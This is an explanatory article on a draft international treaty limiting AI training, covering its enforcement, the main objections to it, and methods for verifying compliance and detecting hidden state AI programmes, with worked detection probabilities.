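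Enforcement would begin with sanctions, extra monitoring and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A member doing so would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This is more orderly than the sabotage that supporters of MAIM expect. But the agreement would not bind states outside it, and the draft's appeal to self-defence would be legally doubtful if no attack was imminent. The United States also seems unlikely to bomb a Chinese data centre over a suspicion, so the threat would be most credible against countries without nuclear weapons.

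The most obvious objection is that neither power would sign. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and shared information about data centres. The incident channel announced in September would be one such step. Scher and colleagues think leaders who believed there was even a 10% chance of human extinction would accept the rest. That may be right, but it leaves open how anyone would convince leaders of the risk.

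Critics can also argue that the agreement would help governments oppress people. It would put the world's computing power in a limited number of monitored buildings, and officials would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. The MIRI researchers reply that a private company or government with sole control of superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. The strength of that reply depends on how likely superintelligence is, whereas the monitoring would start immediately. Narrow limits on what inspectors may collect would reduce the risk of oppression in a democracy, but a dictatorship would be free to collect more.

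A technical objection is that the limits wouldn't stay safe. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the ban on research failed and this continued for three years, 16 chips could do what 432 can do now. Officials would then have to monitor machines that ordinary people own, which the draft itself describes as morally undesirable.

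The draft may also have come too late, because it restricts training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models. The MIRI researchers who wrote it warn that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive controls on its use. It is debatable whether OpenAI's Astra is such a model, but its reported hacking ability brings it much closer than any model available when they wrote the draft.

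For deliberately harmful AI, the rule on further training matters most. A military unit that used 10^24 operations to adapt an open-weight model for hacking would exceed the limit tenfold, and its 300 chips would be far too many to keep outside a monitored facility. But the unit could also break the rules by performing 10^23 operations without approval on 16 unmonitored chips, which would take 73 days on the draft's assumptions about speed.

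### Ways to find a hidden programme

Much of the work on verification builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are processing. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check that the recorded steps produce those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

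Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a company used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.99^300). But the inspector can sample only chips that the company has declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what declared data centres do from finding undeclared ones. It describes six layers of verification: records on the chip, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a unit with 300 chips would be outside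 their scheme.

| Method | What it can detect | Whether it exists | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from an owner's declared stock | Partly; there are sales records but no international register | Smuggling, or a factory that nobody monitors |
| On-chip records | Forbidden training on a known chip | Not in a form that would resist a state | The owner tampers with the chip or uses an older one |
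| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match what the operator declared | Not yet tested well enough | The operator fakes the declared work |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips or altered equipment | Routine at nuclear sites, but no AI treaty provides for it | Inspectors arrive late or at the wrong building |
| Satellite and power data | Large new sites and unusual electricity use | Yes | The site is small, disguised or off the grid |
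| Intelligence | Orders, purchases, hiring and messages | Yes | The agency looks elsewhere or can't reveal its evidence |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and sites that staff know about | In some countries, with no international channel | Few people know, or they are loyal or afraid |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace most of the other 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But 1% of those, or 10,000 chips, could be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within a year. Knowing which company owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, unless the chip has a working location check.

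A chip's own records would reveal the most about how it has been used, but both sides have to trust the chip. China would worry that an American chip was also copying its secrets, while the United States would worry that Chinese engineers had altered the records. Scher and his co-authors think chips that could resist covert tampering by a capable state are two to five years away. Network taps and power sensors may be ready sooner because technicians could add some of them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that all of these devices can probably be evaded until researchers have solved several technical problems and had skilled attackers test the results.

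Inspectors would find it difficult to know which buildings to inspect, but their job inside a data centre would be fairly easy, since racks of AI servers and their cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else. They could also leave cameras and seals behind. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues.

Satellites and electricity records can help find very large sites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. That much power requires transmission lines and substations that even commercial satellites can photograph. Scher and his co-authors think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000. Below 100 chips, they expect the search to become quite difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious and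 says that even a secret site with 100,000 chips, though difficult to hide, can't be ruled out with full confidence.

A state has several ways to hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data centre on the seabed is technically possible but would be a strange choice, because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. An old mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because lorries and workers arriving there would not look unusual. If the building used to be an aluminium smelter, its heavy electricity use would look normal too, so Scher and his co-authors suggest visiting every smelter.

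Intelligence agencies can look for people and money as well as buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests watching for unusual chip rentals and hiring, interviewing researchers, and running sting operations against those willing to join a secret project. It also warns that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that leaves physical traces. However, there are so few leading researchers that their absence might be noticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb.

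Whistleblowers can expose a hidden AI programme without any new technology, and the Soviet biological programme shows how much one of them can reveal. The MIRI draft would offer them and their families asylum, which matters because domestic whistleblower law won't protect someone who exposes their own government's secret weapon. Suppose each person on a project has a 0.5% chance of speaking out in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 63% with 200 staff, but only about 10% with 20. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will be less likely to expose them.

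### Combining the methods

None of these methods is reliable against a careful state, so a treaty would have to combine them. Suppose five independent methods each have a 30% chance of detecting a hidden site within a year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 83% after one year and 97% after two.

Assuming that the five methods are independent is generous, because a small site in an old factory, with smuggled chips and a few loyal staff, might escape all of them. If half of all hidden sites were like this and each method found 60% of the rest, each would still have a 30% success rate overall. Together, the five would find about 99% of the rest, but only 49% of all hidden sites.

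| Share of hidden sites that no method can detect | Chance that one method finds a site in a year | Chance that five methods find it in a year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| A quarter | 30% | 69% | 75% |
| Half | 30% | 49% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

It would be better to test the methods together, by having a team hide realistic test sites and seeing whether all the methods miss the same ones. Testing each method separately wouldn't reveal a shared blind spot, because the success rate in the second column never changes. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem either. If the shared blind spot is large, the second year of searching finds almost nothing new, and officials could mistake the lack of findings for compliance.

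Governments should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. Satellites, heat sensors and electricity records can all miss a small site disguised as a factory. Suppose half of all sites are disguised well enough to defeat those three methods, but whistleblowers and chip accounting have an independent 30% chance of finding any site. Adding these two methods raises the combined chance of detection from 49% to about 74%. A fourth kind of sensor that the same disguise defeats would help much less than a channel for frightened engineers to report what they know.

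Even with an 83% chance of detection within a year, the site may be found too late. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the five independent methods have only about a 39% chance of finding the site during a 100-day training run. The chance is higher if the search starts while the state is still buying chips and connecting the power, which for a large site takes much longer than the run. A unit that needs only 300 chips can skip most of that preparation, and its site would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket.
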